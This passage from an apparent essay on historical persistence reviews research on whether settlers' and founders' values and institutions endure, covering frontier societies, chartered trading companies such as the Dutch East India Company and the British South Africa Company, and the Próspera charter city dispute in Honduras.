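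Jaime Sevilla attempted an overall rating in a review, also called *Persistence*, on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He reanalysed seven studies, not including the two described above, and concluded that together they offered moderate evidence of lasting causal effects passed down through families. On average, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical variable went with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. For results from natural experiments, such as instrumental variables, the figure was 0.11. With no other variables considered, these would correspond to about 8 per cent and 1 per cent of the modern variation.

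Even those figures are probably too high, since Sevilla chose the results from each paper that best withstood his criticism. He also couldn't tell whether such effects fade with time, which is the most important question for a claim about the very long run. Seven studies of different events, over periods from about 50 to 1,500 years, showed no clear relationship between an effect's age and its size.

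The evidence as a whole makes it likely that some events from centuries ago still have measurable effects, but any particular published estimate is probably inaccurate. Most of the surviving effects are modest, and other causes account for nearly all of the variation among modern places.

### Geography as a rival cause

Places can also stay rich or poor because the land has stayed the same. *The persistence of fortune* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2016) compares regions within countries across the Americas, using archaeologists' and historians' estimates of population density before Columbus. Regions that were densely settled then tend to have more people and higher incomes now. Mexico City, for example, stands on the ruins of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In what is now the United States, Massachusetts and California had the most native inhabitants per square kilometre, and both are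 now among the richest states.

In many of these places, conquest and disease killed nearly all of the original population. The newcomers had a different language, religion, law and technology, yet prosperity stayed in roughly the same locations. The original population's institutions and values probably did not produce that continuity.

Good farmland, rivers and a coast would attract both pre-colonial and modern populations. *The Persistence of Fortune* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo 2012), an earlier version of the study, controlled for these along with temperature, rainfall and altitude, and pre-colonial density still predicted modern density. The two economists suggest that towns also attract people because people are already there. Tenochtitlan was on a small, swampy island with an unreliable climate, but Cortés valued its markets, craftsmen and labour. A city's location can therefore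 depend on its founders long after their beliefs have disappeared.

Maloney and Valencia Caicedo did find a role for institutions. In Brazil, Colombia and the United States, the three countries with suitable records, prosperous regions tended to stay prosperous, but this tendency was weaker where slavery had been more common.

Their results seem to conflict with another finding by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, that the colonized countries that were richest in 1500 are now among the poorest. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo reproduce this reversal when they compare whole countries in the Americas. National laws and policies can change the ranking of countries while geography preserves the ranking of regions within each one. Comparing only regions within a country therefore tends to miss the effect of national institutions, while comparing only countries may confuse that effect with the effect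 of geography.

Voth discusses the German city of Königsberg, which the Soviet Union took after the Second World War and renamed Kaliningrad. Within a few years, Soviet citizens had almost completely replaced its German population. Michael Fritsch and his colleagues found that the industries with many self-employed people in 1925 still had many in 2010. They suggested that the new residents had recognized the area's potential for small business and passed this awareness on to their children through half a century of communism. Voth thinks it more likely that the Soviets repaired the surviving factories and infrastructure, which kept the same industries in the same places. He notes that once the researchers controlled for the industries present in 1925, the earlier rates of self-employment no longer predicted the later ones.

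### Effects, institutions and values

Writers on persistence often move between three claims that need different evidence: that an effect of the founding survives, that the founding institution survives, and that the founders' values survive.

The mita is the clearest case of an effect that outlasted its institution. The forced labour ended in 1812. If Dell is right, its effects lasted because roads, schools and land titles take a long time to catch up. The villages it impoverished share few of the beliefs of the Spanish officials who designed it. Linking modern poverty to those officials' decisions would therefore show that founders can do lasting damage, but not that they can pass on their beliefs.

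Institutions can survive for reasons that have little to do with belief in them. Acemoglu and his colleagues propose three. New rulers may find it cheaper to use the existing institutions than to build better ones. If colonial rule left power with a small elite, each member gets a large share of what the state extracts and so has a reason to keep extracting. And people who have invested under one set of rules will defend those rules.

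Latin America's independence leaders rejected Spain's authority but kept its monopolies and trade regulations for most of the nineteenth century. Guatemala brought back forced labour for its coffee estates and kept it until 1945. Many of these rulers would have called themselves enemies of the colonial founders, but they used the founders' methods for their own benefit. The colonial way of governing therefore survived without the loyalty to the Spanish Crown that had originally justified it.

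The survival of values is the hardest to establish because, as on Tristan, lasting conditions may produce the same values without any influence from the founders. If people in a poor region trust each other less, their poverty may be the reason. Studying migrants and their children can help separate the two explanations, because they have left the region but may still hold values passed down in their families. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors came from areas heavily raided for slaves were less trusting even if they now lived elsewhere. Sevilla considered this one of only two studies, among the seven he examined, that gave good evidence that families pass on values. He also found that the result depended on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who made up a large part of the sample.

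Families alone are unlikely to preserve a value for centuries. Voth cites a German survey in which parents' answers about trust and risk accounted for 7 to 11 per cent of the variation in their grown-up children's answers, or a correlation of about 0.3. If values passed only from parent to child at that rate, the correlation across eight generations, or about 200 years, would be 0.3⁸, which is less than 0.0001. Surveys measure attitudes badly, so the true resemblance must be closer, but even a parent-child correlation of 0.7 would fall to about 0.06 over the same period. Values that last for centuries therefore need support from outside the family, such as churches, schools, laws or neighbours who share them.

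People sometimes recover an old value after a long gap. Ottoman armies burned and plundered many Austrian towns during their campaigns against Vienna in 1529 and 1683. Christian Ochsner and Felix Roesel, whose work Voth describes, found that these towns were no more right-wing than others for most of the twentieth century. After the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005, its support rose more in these towns than in others. A researcher who compared only the sieges with the later votes would have concluded that the townspeople had inherited 300 years of hostility, when politicians had revived a memory that no longer affected how people voted. A society that speaks constantly of its founders may likewise have rediscovered them.

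## Was it the founders or the frontier that made settler values?

As on Tristan, a settler society's values may come from its founders or from the place they settled, and two kinds of comparison could separate these explanations. If founders matter most, similar people who settle in different environments should build similar societies, and different people who settle side by side should stay different. If the environment matters most, the similar people should grow apart and the different people should grow alike. Historical cases only roughly fit either comparison, because most settlers chose where to go.

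### Free land and simple societies

The American historian Frederick Jackson Turner made the best-known case for the frontier in an 1893 essay, *The Significance of the Frontier in American History*. Many historians of his time traced American institutions back to England, and from there to the tribes of early Germany. Turner thought this missed what was new about the country. He described pioneers who arrived in the wilderness with European habits, found them useless and lived for a while much as the native people did. They then built up a more complicated society again, different from the one they had left. Americans repeated this process as the edge of settlement moved west, and Turner believed that it had made them individualistic, mobile and democratic. The "free land" he wrote about was free to settlers after the government had taken it from its inhabitants.

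In *The Simplification of Europe Overseas* (1977), the Canadian geographer Cole Harris argued that settler societies became simpler than Europe after the settlers arrived. Hartz had thought they were simpler because only part of Europe had emigrated. Harris thought most colonists wanted a farm that would support their own family. Where land was cheap they could get one, so few people had to work for a landlord or pay him a high rent. Where markets were hard to reach, a rich man also had little to gain from a bigger farm, because he couldn't sell the surplus. These conditions produced a society of family farms with few class distinctions, which lasted until land ran short or trade improved.

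Harris and Leonard Guelke compared early French Canada with the Dutch colony at the Cape of Good Hope. Hartz had classed Canada as feudal and the Cape as liberal, but Harris and Guelke found that cheap land and poor markets had produced similar rural societies in both. Lords in French Canada had a legal right to rents, but it was worth little while land was plentiful.

In his half of *The Appalachian Frontier* (Mitchell and Newton 1988), Robert Mitchell objects that land in early America was not so easy to get. Colonists usually received it according to their standing in England. By the end of the first generation in Rowley, Massachusetts, a tenth of the landowners held 45 per cent of the town's land. But Mitchell also says that most heads of household in early New England owned land. This is the most important part of Harris's argument, because a family with its own farm could refuse to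 work for a neighbour, even one with ten times as much land.

Cheap land also helps explain why several founders' plans failed. Lord Baltimore wanted Maryland to have manors, manorial courts and a landed aristocracy, and William Penn wanted farming villages in Pennsylvania. Settlers in both colonies spread out on separate family farms instead. Locke's constitution for Carolina probably failed for similar reasons. Even in southern New England, according to Mitchell, colonists formed only about twenty farming villages in the seventeenth century, many of which lasted less than a generation. These settlers gave up arrangements that required them to live close together or depend on a lord, but they kept much else, including private landownership, the nuclear family and English common law.

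### The same founders elsewhere, and different founders next door

In 1630, the year Puritans founded Boston, other Puritans were settling Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua. They soon took up large-scale slavery and privateering, the licensed robbery of foreign ships. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, cite the colony as an example of how fast people can abandon traditional values. Its founders shared the religion of the Massachusetts colonists, so the case is hard to reconcile with the view that a founding creed decides the outcome. But the colonies differed in their institutions as well as their climate. Karen Kupperman, whose history of the colony Giuliano and Nunn rely on, stressed that its investors stayed in England and kept control of the land, while settlers in Massachusetts owned their farms and governed themselves.

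Massachusetts provides evidence of the founders' influence. Mitchell describes a study by David Allen of five early towns whose settlers came from different parts of England. Rowley's settlers reproduced the open fields and rigid ranks of east Yorkshire. Nearby Newbury had the varied farming and social mobility of southern England, and Ipswich had the separate farms, craftsmen and merchants of its namesake in East Anglia. The towns had similar land and the same colonial government, so the settlers must have brought most of these differences with them. The study covers the towns' first decades, so it is better evidence of what colonists tried to rebuild than of what lasted.

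The prairie on both sides of the Canada–US border allows a later comparison. *The Frontier and Images of the Canadian West in the Settlement Era* describes a view, popular in the 1930s, that Canadian cowboys were more British and more conservative than American ones, and that Canadians settled in isolated pockets rather than along an advancing line. This would suggest that different settlers could make different societies on the same grassland. The view may exaggerate the contrast, though, because Canadian nationalists were then looking for ways to distinguish their country from Britain and the United States.

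### Years on the frontier

Economists have tried to measure the effects of the American frontier. In *Frontier Culture*, Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020) used the old census definition of the frontier line, the edge of the area with at least two people per square mile. They counted a county as being on the frontier while it was close to this line and still thinly settled. A county's "total frontier experience" was the number of years it spent on the frontier between 1790 and 1890, which ranged from zero to several decades.

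The main measure of historical individualism was how rare children's first names were. Parents who choose a rare name presumably care more about their child standing out than parents who choose a very popular one. Frontier counties had more rare names, and also more men and more adults of working age. Long after the frontier had closed, people in counties that had spent longer on it were more opposed to redistribution and regulation, more likely to want cuts in welfare spending, and more likely to vote Republican. The pattern held within both the North and the South, and in both urban and rural areas.

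People who disliked government might have gone to the frontier, or living there might have made them dislike it. Bazzi and colleagues compared the names parents gave their children before and after moving there. If parents had already given rarer names before leaving, the frontier was attracting individualists. If the same parents gave rarer names after arriving, life there was probably changing them. The study found signs of both. Comparing children in the same family also helps answer the objection that a county of people from many places will have a wide variety of names even if nobody in it is an individualist.

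To check whether frontier experience itself mattered, they also used the number of immigrants arriving nationwide. When many arrived, the frontier moved west faster, so a county in its path left the frontier sooner for reasons unrelated to its own soil or people. The check is sensible, but Kelly's objection to persistence studies still applies.

Historians criticized the paper sharply online. Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis*, a blog post about the dispute, calls Turner's thesis "famous (if outdated)". The paper supports only part of that thesis, and that part is only partly an argument that the environment shaped settlers' values. If individualists were more likely to move west, the frontier's character came partly from its founders, although the land affected who settled there, as Zelinsky's doctrine would allow.

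### When a few people own the frontier

Turner compared the American frontier only with European frontiers, which were fortified lines between crowded countries. García-Jimeno and Robinson (2011), in *The Myth of the Frontier*, compared it with frontiers in the rest of the Americas. They used maps and, where they could, the same limit of two people per square mile to estimate how much of each of 21 countries was frontier in about 1850. Frontier made up 72.5 per cent of the United States, roughly 75 per cent of Brazil, 64 per cent of Costa Rica and 100 per cent of Uruguay. Only El Salvador and Haiti clearly had none. If open land made countries democratic and prosperous, it should have done so in much of Latin America.

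They argue that open land had different effects depending on who already held power. The United States offered settlers small farms under the Homestead Act of 1862, and Costa Rica and Colombia enforced somewhat similar laws. In Argentina, Chile and Guatemala, elites gave frontier land to themselves and their associates. Argentina's laws were generous on paper, but officials broke their promises and local elites interfered, so settlers struggled to keep the land they had cleared. In such countries, the frontier gave the ruling group more to hand out to its supporters.

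García-Jimeno and Robinson tested this with a score from 1 to 7 for how far institutions limited a country's chief executive in 1850. They estimated income per person in 2007 from the frontier share, this score and the product of the two. In their main estimate, 10 more percentage points of frontier go with about $200 less income per person where the score is 1, about $2,200 more where it is 3, and about $6,900 more where it is 7. Nine countries, nearly half the sample, scored 1, so for them the estimate links a larger frontier to slightly lower income.

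The loss of $200 is too small to distinguish from zero in so few countries, and the large gain at the top depends heavily on the United States and Canada, the only countries that scored 7. The results for democracy were also closer to Turner's view. García-Jimeno and Robinson found no sign that a frontier harmed democracy, even where rulers had been unconstrained, and after 1950 a larger frontier was associated with more democracy regardless of earlier institutions. They call their findings tentative. The historical accounts of who received the land are stronger evidence than the regression because they show how an elite could use a frontier to preserve its position.

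The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why open land could make people less free. If anyone can have a farm, nobody will work for a landowner unless the landowner can force them to. Plentiful land therefore encourages either a society of small farmers or one of slaves and serfs, depending on whether the government is willing to enforce bondage. The Chesapeake colonies had both cheap land and slavery. Harris's argument explains a colony's equality only where the powerful could not, or did not, force others to work.

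The way land was first divided can also have lasting effects within one country. Cory Smith (2024), in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, studied places where a checkerboard formula made the initial concentration of ownership nearly random between neighbouring areas. Concentrated ownership reduced modern land values by 4.5 per cent. Over 150 years, the effects he measured shrank to between 23 and 64 per cent of their historical size.

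### Japan's northern frontier

Nearly all these frontiers had European settlers, so they can't show whether frontier life has the same effect on people from a very different culture. Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, provides a test. The Ainu, its indigenous people, lived there by hunting and gathering until the Japanese government began to settle the island in the second half of the nineteenth century. The government first sent unemployed samurai, partly to guard against Russia, and farmers looking for land followed.

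In 2006, the psychologist Shinobu Kitayama and his colleagues tested whether people in Hokkaido had moved from the Japanese emphasis on harmony with others towards the American emphasis on personal goals. In one experiment, they used the tendency of people who choose between two things they like equally to then prefer the one they chose. Americans show this effect when they choose in private, while mainland Japanese show it mainly when something reminds them of other people. Students raised in Hokkaido behaved like the Americans. Takemura and Arimoto (2008) repeated the experiment with a different reminder and found a consistent result. Critics have since shown that part of the effect is a statistical artefact, because a person's choice reveals a preference that the first rating missed. That doesn't easily explain why the reminder had opposite effects in the two groups.

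Other findings are less clear. Tsuda and Ishii's *自発的移住と独立的エートス* ("Voluntary settlement and the ethos of independence") found that people in Hokkaido were more motivated by tasks they had chosen without thinking of others, as Kitayama would predict, but the difference did not appear when people rated their own motivation. The University of Michigan's *'Cowboy' culture can be seen in some Japanese*, which publicized the early work, reported that Hokkaido-born people's attitudes to independence were similar to Americans' and very different from other Japanese people's, but later work by the same group suggests a mixture.

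Ishii, Kitayama and Uchida (2014), in *Voluntary settlement and its consequences on predictors of happiness*, asked students what they had felt in ten everyday situations, and tested whether happiness was linked to pride or to closeness to others. After a problem with a family member, for example, the Hokkaido-born students' happiness was strongly linked to closeness (0.69) and hardly at all to pride (0.05), whereas the Americans' happiness was linked to pride (0.43) and hardly at all to closeness (0.04). In more solitary situations, such as being overloaded with work, the Hokkaido students were more like the Americans. Ishii and colleagues conclude that Hokkaido's culture combines frontier independence with the mainland culture the settlers brought.

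The Hokkaido evidence has the same problem as the evidence from American counties. The study included students at Hokkaido University who had been born on the mainland and had lived in Hokkaido for an average of five months. Their answers were broadly similar to those of the Hokkaido-born, though five months is very little time for life in a region whose frontier closed generations ago to change anyone. Mainlanders with an independent outlook may be more likely to choose a university in Hokkaido, an explanation that Kitayama's group raised in 2006 for a similar result. If independent people have been moving there since the nineteenth century, selective migration could account for much of what the frontier hypothesis was meant to explain.

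### Too many men

Self-selection is less of a problem in studying Australia because officials decided where convicts went. Britain transported about 160,000 convicts there between 1788 and 1868, more than five men for every woman. Men's own preferences therefore don't fully explain why some areas had a large surplus of men.

Victoria Baranov, Ralph De Haas and Pauline Grosjean compared these areas in *Men* (2023). Areas where men most outnumbered women among the convicts now have more violence and male suicide, and men and women there are more likely to work in traditionally male and female jobs. People there were more likely to vote against same-sex marriage in the 2017 national vote, and boys, but not girls, are more likely to be bullied at school. Baranov and her co-authors favour the explanation that men competed for the few women available and came to value toughness, and that families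 and schools passed this on long after the numbers evened out.

In this account, the make-up of the founding party mattered, but its beliefs did not. The same convicts might have left different norms if there had been as many women as men. Hartz looked for the source of Australian attitudes in the opinions of English radicals, so he would have missed such a cause. The historian Russel Ward had already offered another rival explanation in *The Australian Legend* (1958), which traced the country's "mateship" to the outback, where hired men on large sheep stations depended on one another. As in Argentina, land ownership mattered, since Australia's frontier produced many wage workers and relatively few of Turner's independent farmers.

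Kelly's objection applies to this study too, but officials' control over the convicts makes it one of the better attempts to separate what founders were like from where they chose to go.

### When tradition pays

Giuliano and Nunn offer a general theory of when people should keep their ancestors' ways. In their model, the environment is in one of two states, and each state has one right action. The right action adds β to a person's payoff and the wrong one subtracts β. A "traditionalist" copies somebody from the previous generation. A "learner" works out the right action but gives up κ of the payoff to do so. In each generation there is a chance Δ of a shock, after which the two states are equally likely.

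Copying works well while plenty of other people are learners, because the copied person is then likely to have been right recently. As more people copy, mistakes survive longer and copying pays less. The two types settle at the point where they do equally well, and solving for it gives a share of traditionalists of

(κ − βΔ) / (κ(1 − Δ)).

If the right action has a payoff of 10 and learning reduces the payoff by 4, 92 per cent of people follow tradition when the chance of a shock is 5 per cent per generation. The share falls to 63 per cent when the chance is 20 per cent, and to 36 per cent at 30 per cent. When the chance is 40 per cent, nobody follows tradition.

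To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used ice cores, tree rings and similar records to estimate the average temperature in each twenty-year generation from 500 to 1900. They then measured how much it varied between generations in the places where each people's ancestors lived. Descendants of people from places where it varied more say that tradition is less important, and customs such as cousin marriage and polygamy have persisted less among them. Among children of immigrants living in the same American city, those whose ancestors lived in less stable climates are less likely to marry within their group or to speak its language at home. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada with such ancestors are also less likely to speak their ancestral language.

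Comparisons within one city are the most convincing because the people in them now live in the same environment. The language results for Indigenous people are harder to interpret, since governments forced many of their children into schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. All four tests also rely on climate differences between broad regions, which differ in many other ways. Still, they support the same conclusion, and the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on climate alone.

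In the model, a colony that lands somewhere entirely unlike home is certain to experience a shock, so copying one's parents is worth nothing on average in the first generation, while learning is still worth 6. The colonists who work things out for themselves do better, and others copy them. If the new land then stays much the same, following tradition becomes worthwhile again, but that tradition consists of what the first generation learned after it landed. A colony could therefore be devoted to its founders while having abandoned most of what they brought. Zelinsky would then be right that the first settlers matter most, and Turner would be right that the wilderness changed them.

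The model covers only customs that can be right or wrong for an environment. Religious belief, speech and family names don't affect whether a crop grows, so they should survive a move better than farming methods or rules about land. The early American colonies roughly fit this pattern. But the political values at issue in Hartz's theory, such as equality and obedience to rank, depend heavily on who can get land and who must work for others, so they are among the values that new surroundings are most likely to change. Bazzi and Fiszbein also suggest that people and their environment may shape each other most in new communities, where everyone is a migrant and there is no established culture to join.

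Founders who want their values to survive in a very unfamiliar place need a way to make those values hard to abandon. Lord Baltimore had a charter and a plan for manors in Maryland, but settlers could get land of their own in neighboring Virginia. The elites of Argentina and Guatemala controlled both the law and the land, so they could keep an old social order on frontiers that might otherwise have undermined it.

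## What became of governments founded by trading companies?

From about 1600, several European states created chartered companies, which were private companies whose charters gave them powers of government, such as making laws or waging war. Their investors mainly wanted profits, but some of their colonies became countries. Because these companies started with control of both the law and the land, they had, on paper, a better chance than almost any other founder of imposing their arrangements on the people who came later.

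### How a charter worked

A charter made a group of investors into a corporation, which could own property, go to court, and outlive its members. It usually also gave them a monopoly, which barred the ruler's other subjects from trading in a named region. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope for fifteen years, and Charles II's charter of 1661 let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 gave it a monopoly over a similar region for twenty-one years. It also let the company act for the Dutch state in signing treaties, building forts, and appointing governors and judges.

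A charter bound only the subjects of the ruler who issued it, not rival empires or the people living in the region, so a company had to get its territory by treaty, purchase or force. The state could also take back what it had given, by refusing to renew a charter or by changing its terms. In England, the Crown could bring a case called *quo warranto* ("by what warrant"), which required a company to justify its powers in court.

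In *The Company-State* (2011), the historian Philip Stern argues that the East India Company was already a government in the seventeenth century in Madras, Bombay and St Helena, where it ran courts, raised taxes and tried to regulate its subjects' conduct. Older accounts describe a trading firm that became a government almost by accident after it won the battle of Plassey, in Bengal, in 1757.

*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, explains why states gave companies such powers. Rulers wanted distant trade and territory but lacked the money and officials to get them, and investors would take the risk in return for a monopoly. The bargain became less attractive as the companies' wars grew more expensive and Europeans came to think that only states should wage war and make law. European governments chartered companies again in Africa in the late nineteenth century,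 but most of these did badly as businesses.

### Four companies and their settlers

Company directors found it as hard to supervise their colonies as rulers did, because letters took months to arrive and the settlers had their own interests.

| Company | Charter | Colony | End of company rule | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Company | 1606 | Virginia, from 1607 | 1624 | English Crown |
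| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | The Cape, from 1652 | 1795 | Britain |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | Rupert's Land, around Hudson Bay | 1870 | Canada |
| British South Africa Company | 1889 | Southern Rhodesia, from 1890 | 1923 | White settlers, under the Crown |

The Virginia Company governed from London, unlike the Massachusetts Bay Company, whose leaders emigrated and took their charter with them. At first the Virginia Company imposed martial law on Jamestown and had the settlers work its land. Most of them died and few people wanted to replace them, so in 1618 the directors offered better terms. Anyone who paid for passage to Virginia would receive 50 acres per passenger, and the colonists could elect an assembly. The assembly met in the summer of 1619 with 22 elected members, and its laws needed the company's approval.

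These reforms did not save the company. In 1622 the Powhatan, whose land the settlers were taking, killed almost 350 of them. A royal inquiry followed, and in 1624 the court of King's Bench annulled the company's charter. James I made no provision for the assembly, but the colonists kept meeting, and in 1639 Charles I formally accepted it. The company's land rule also lasted for most of the century, and planters used it to claim 50 acres for each servant they imported, and often for each enslaved African. The assembly now decided most questions of labour and voting. It made slavery hereditary, and in 1670 it took the vote from free men without property. The company had allowed elections to attract settlers, who then used the assembly to build a society the directors had not planned.

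The Dutch East India Company went to the Cape to supply its passing ships with food and water. In 1657 it released a few employees to farm as "free burghers", who had to sell their produce to the company at prices it set. The company forbade them to enslave the local Khoikhoi but brought in enslaved people from elsewhere in Africa and from Asia. In 1717 the directors asked their officials at the Cape whether free European workers would be better than slaves, and all but one preferred slavery. Hartz thought Calvinist theology lay behind Dutch slavery in South Africa, but the officials' arguments were mainly about cost and who would do the work. By the 1790s, enslaved people slightly outnumbered the burghers.

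The burghers had no elected assembly, and many moved inland to large cattle farms, which the company let for a small yearly fee and could barely supervise. In 1795 burghers in two frontier districts rejected the company's authority, and a British force took the colony later that year. The Dutch state then took over the bankrupt company. Britain abolished slavery at the Cape in 1834 and opened an elected parliament there in 1854, so neither the colony's labour system nor its franchise stayed as it had been under the company. But new laws made it a crime for a servant to break a contract, which helped farmers keep control of their workers, and South Africa repealed the last of these laws only in 1974. The company's legal system has lasted longest, and South African courts still apply the Roman-Dutch law that its officials brought to the Cape.

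The Hudson's Bay Company's charter made it the owner of all the land that drains into Hudson Bay, more than a third of modern Canada. In practice it governed very little of that land. Its employees lived at trading posts and bought furs from Indigenous hunters, who ran their own affairs. The main settlement, at Red River in what is now Manitoba, began in 1812. Most people there were Métis, descendants of Indigenous women and European fur traders. The company chose their governor and council. In 1849 a court at Red River convicted a Métis trader, Guillaume Sayer, of breaking the fur monopoly. With an armed Métis crowd outside, the court let him go unpunished, and the company could no longer enforce its monopoly there.

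In 1870 Canada took over the territory and paid the company £300,000. Nobody had consulted the Métis, who set up their own government under Louis Riel and negotiated the terms on which Red River became the province of Manitoba, with an elected legislature. Canada then wrote its own homestead law. The company kept a twentieth of the land in the fertile part of the prairies and sold it to farmers over the following decades. It left fewer rules behind than the other three companies, probably because it had governed so few settlers, but it lasted much longer as a business and ran department stores until 2025.

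Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company based its claim on a mining concession his agents had obtained from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, who soon disowned it. In 1890 the company sent in a column of settlers, having promised each a farm of about 3,000 acres and some gold claims, and three years later it conquered the Ndebele. It moved many Africans onto reserves and charged ten shillings a year for each hut, which pushed men into wage work. Its officials also conscripted workers, which helped provoke the uprisings of 1896 and 1897.

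Britain then made the company accept a council with some elected members. The vote depended on literacy and on income or property, not on race, but nearly all the voters were white. They came to resent a company that ran the country for shareholders abroad. In 1918 Britain's highest court for colonial cases ruled that the unsold land belonged to the Crown, not the company. In 1922 the voters chose self-government over union with South Africa by 8,774 to 5,989.

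The new settler government kept the company's reserves. In 1930 it extended the division of land with a law that assigned about half the country to whites, who were about 5% of the population. White farmers still owned much of the best land in 2000, 77 years after company rule ended. The company had also adopted the law of the Cape, so courts in what is now Zimbabwe still apply the Dutch company's Roman-Dutch law.

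In all four cases the company lost power to its settlers or to a state, and usually both helped remove it. The successors kept the rules that gave them land and workers, while the monopolies, which had benefited only the shareholders, disappeared. This fits the suggestion by Acemoglu and his colleagues that new rulers keep the institutions they can use. Virginia's assembly survived for the same reason, since its members wanted to keep it.

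### Fourteen years of rubber

These histories show which rules survived but not how much they affected later generations. The best measurement of a company's legacy comes from the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium held as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave Abir and Anversoise, two companies in which he was a majority shareholder, the sole right to collect rubber in two large areas. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Armed guards imprisoned, whipped or killed those who fell short, and killed or replaced village chiefs who would not cooperate. The companies left in 1906, when the rubber was nearly exhausted and European critics were condemning their methods.

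Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, compared people on either side of the old concession borders. Most of the interior was unmapped in 1892, so the contracts defined the two concessions by river basins, and their borders match no modern political boundary. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people living just inside the borders had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a sample that averaged about five years. They were also about a quarter less wealthy, measured by their possessions, and shorter for their age.

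The t statistics for schooling and wealth are only a little above 2, and Kelly found that random maps often produce values that large when researchers compare two sides of a line. Lowes and Montero partly address this problem by repeating the comparison at the edges of Congo's other major river basins, where they mostly found smaller gaps. The violence is also well documented, so a lasting effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

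To find out how fourteen years of company rule could matter a century later, they questioned 520 people in Gemena, a town that grew up near one of the borders after the companies had left. People whose families came from inside the border were 35 percentage points less likely to say that their village chief had been elected, and they reported that their chiefs did less to maintain roads and schools. Hereditary chiefs existed before the companies arrived. In the few ethnic groups near the border with older records, nearly all headmen had inherited their position. But the companies' appointees may have founded ruling families that were hard to remove when other villages later began to hold elections.

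People with ancestors from inside the border were also more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers had learned to rely on one another because their chiefs no longer protected them. If so, the companies changed local values, but the new values came from villagers protecting themselves against the companies, not from the beliefs of the men who ran them.

### Company borders and landlords in India

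The East India Company annexed most of India in stages and left the rest to local princes who accepted British control of their defence and foreign policy. After the uprising of 1857, the Crown took over the company's government and stopped annexing territory. The division between British and princely territory therefore lasted until independence in 1947, with princes ruling about 45 per cent of the land and 23 per cent of the people.

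The British had tended to annex the better farmland, so a simple comparison of directly and indirectly ruled territory would mislead. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognize adopted heirs and tried to annex any state whose ruler died without a natural one. Eight states had such a death in those years and the company kept four of them, whereas it annexed only three of the other 65. Whether a ruler died without a natural heir in those years was largely a matter of chance, so Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, used these deaths as an instrumental variable for direct rule.

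She estimated that in 1981 and 1991, districts that had been under direct British rule had 37 per cent fewer villages with a middle school and 46 per cent fewer with a good road. As a check, she looked at states whose rulers died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed such states, and found no similar gap. The princes may have governed better because they stayed in office longer than British officials and could lose their thrones. The British deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 states she studied, and in 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had held their posts for less than a year. But the evidence comes from only four annexed states, and the overall gap in public services was just significant at the 5 per cent level under a stricter test for small samples.

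The company had governed those four states for ten years at most before the Crown took over, so the gaps mainly reflect ninety years of Crown rule in places that the company chose. The gaps have since largely closed. In *The Colonial Legacy in India*, Iyer and Weir (2024) repeated the analysis with later censuses. The estimated gap in middle schools was still about 8 percentage points in 2001, though no longer statistically significant, and by 2011 it was below 1 point. Iyer and Weir credit government programmes intended to bring schools, clinics and roads to every part of the country.

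One of the company's land rules may have had a longer effect. In Bengal and some other provinces it made landlords responsible for collecting the land tax from their tenants, while elsewhere it dealt with individual farmers or whole villages. India abolished the landlord system after independence, but between 1988 and 2011 crop yields were still about 20 per cent higher in districts that had not had it. The landlord districts had been more productive in colonial times, but they fell behind in the late 1960s, when new seeds reached India and their farmers were slower to adopt them. Iyer and Weir's instrumental-variable estimates for the same years as the yield figures still show a gap for wheat but no clear one for rice or for all crops together, so it is less certain that the landlord system caused the 20 per cent difference.

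### Próspera

Honduras Próspera Inc., a private company, has recently tried to found its own jurisdiction on the Caribbean island of Roatán in Honduras. The company organizes and runs Próspera, which calls itself a "startup city" and has its own charter, bylaws and tax rules. According to Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera*, private arbitrators settle most disputes there by default, even if the parties' contract doesn't mention arbitration. Próspera's investors include people linked to Peter Thiel, the co-founder of the software company Palantir.

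The company's powers came from a disputed Honduran law on special economic zones, known as ZEDEs. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, a critical account on an Italian campaign site, reports that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version in 2012. Congress removed four of the judges that December and passed a new version the next year. A later Congress repealed the zones' legal basis in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in September 2024. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges also decided, by eight votes to seven, that the ruling cancelled the zones from their creation.

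Próspera has carried on, and in September 2026 it swore in a civil prosecutor whose duties include enforcing its rules and collecting its taxes, according to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026). Days later, the Honduran state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing him and another man linked to the zone of treason and usurping public functions. The company said it was not a party to the complaint, proposed talks and offered to bring in more than $1 billion in investment if it could reach an agreement to operate, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The state's chief lawyer has said that he must enforce the ruling but is willing to discuss a settlement.

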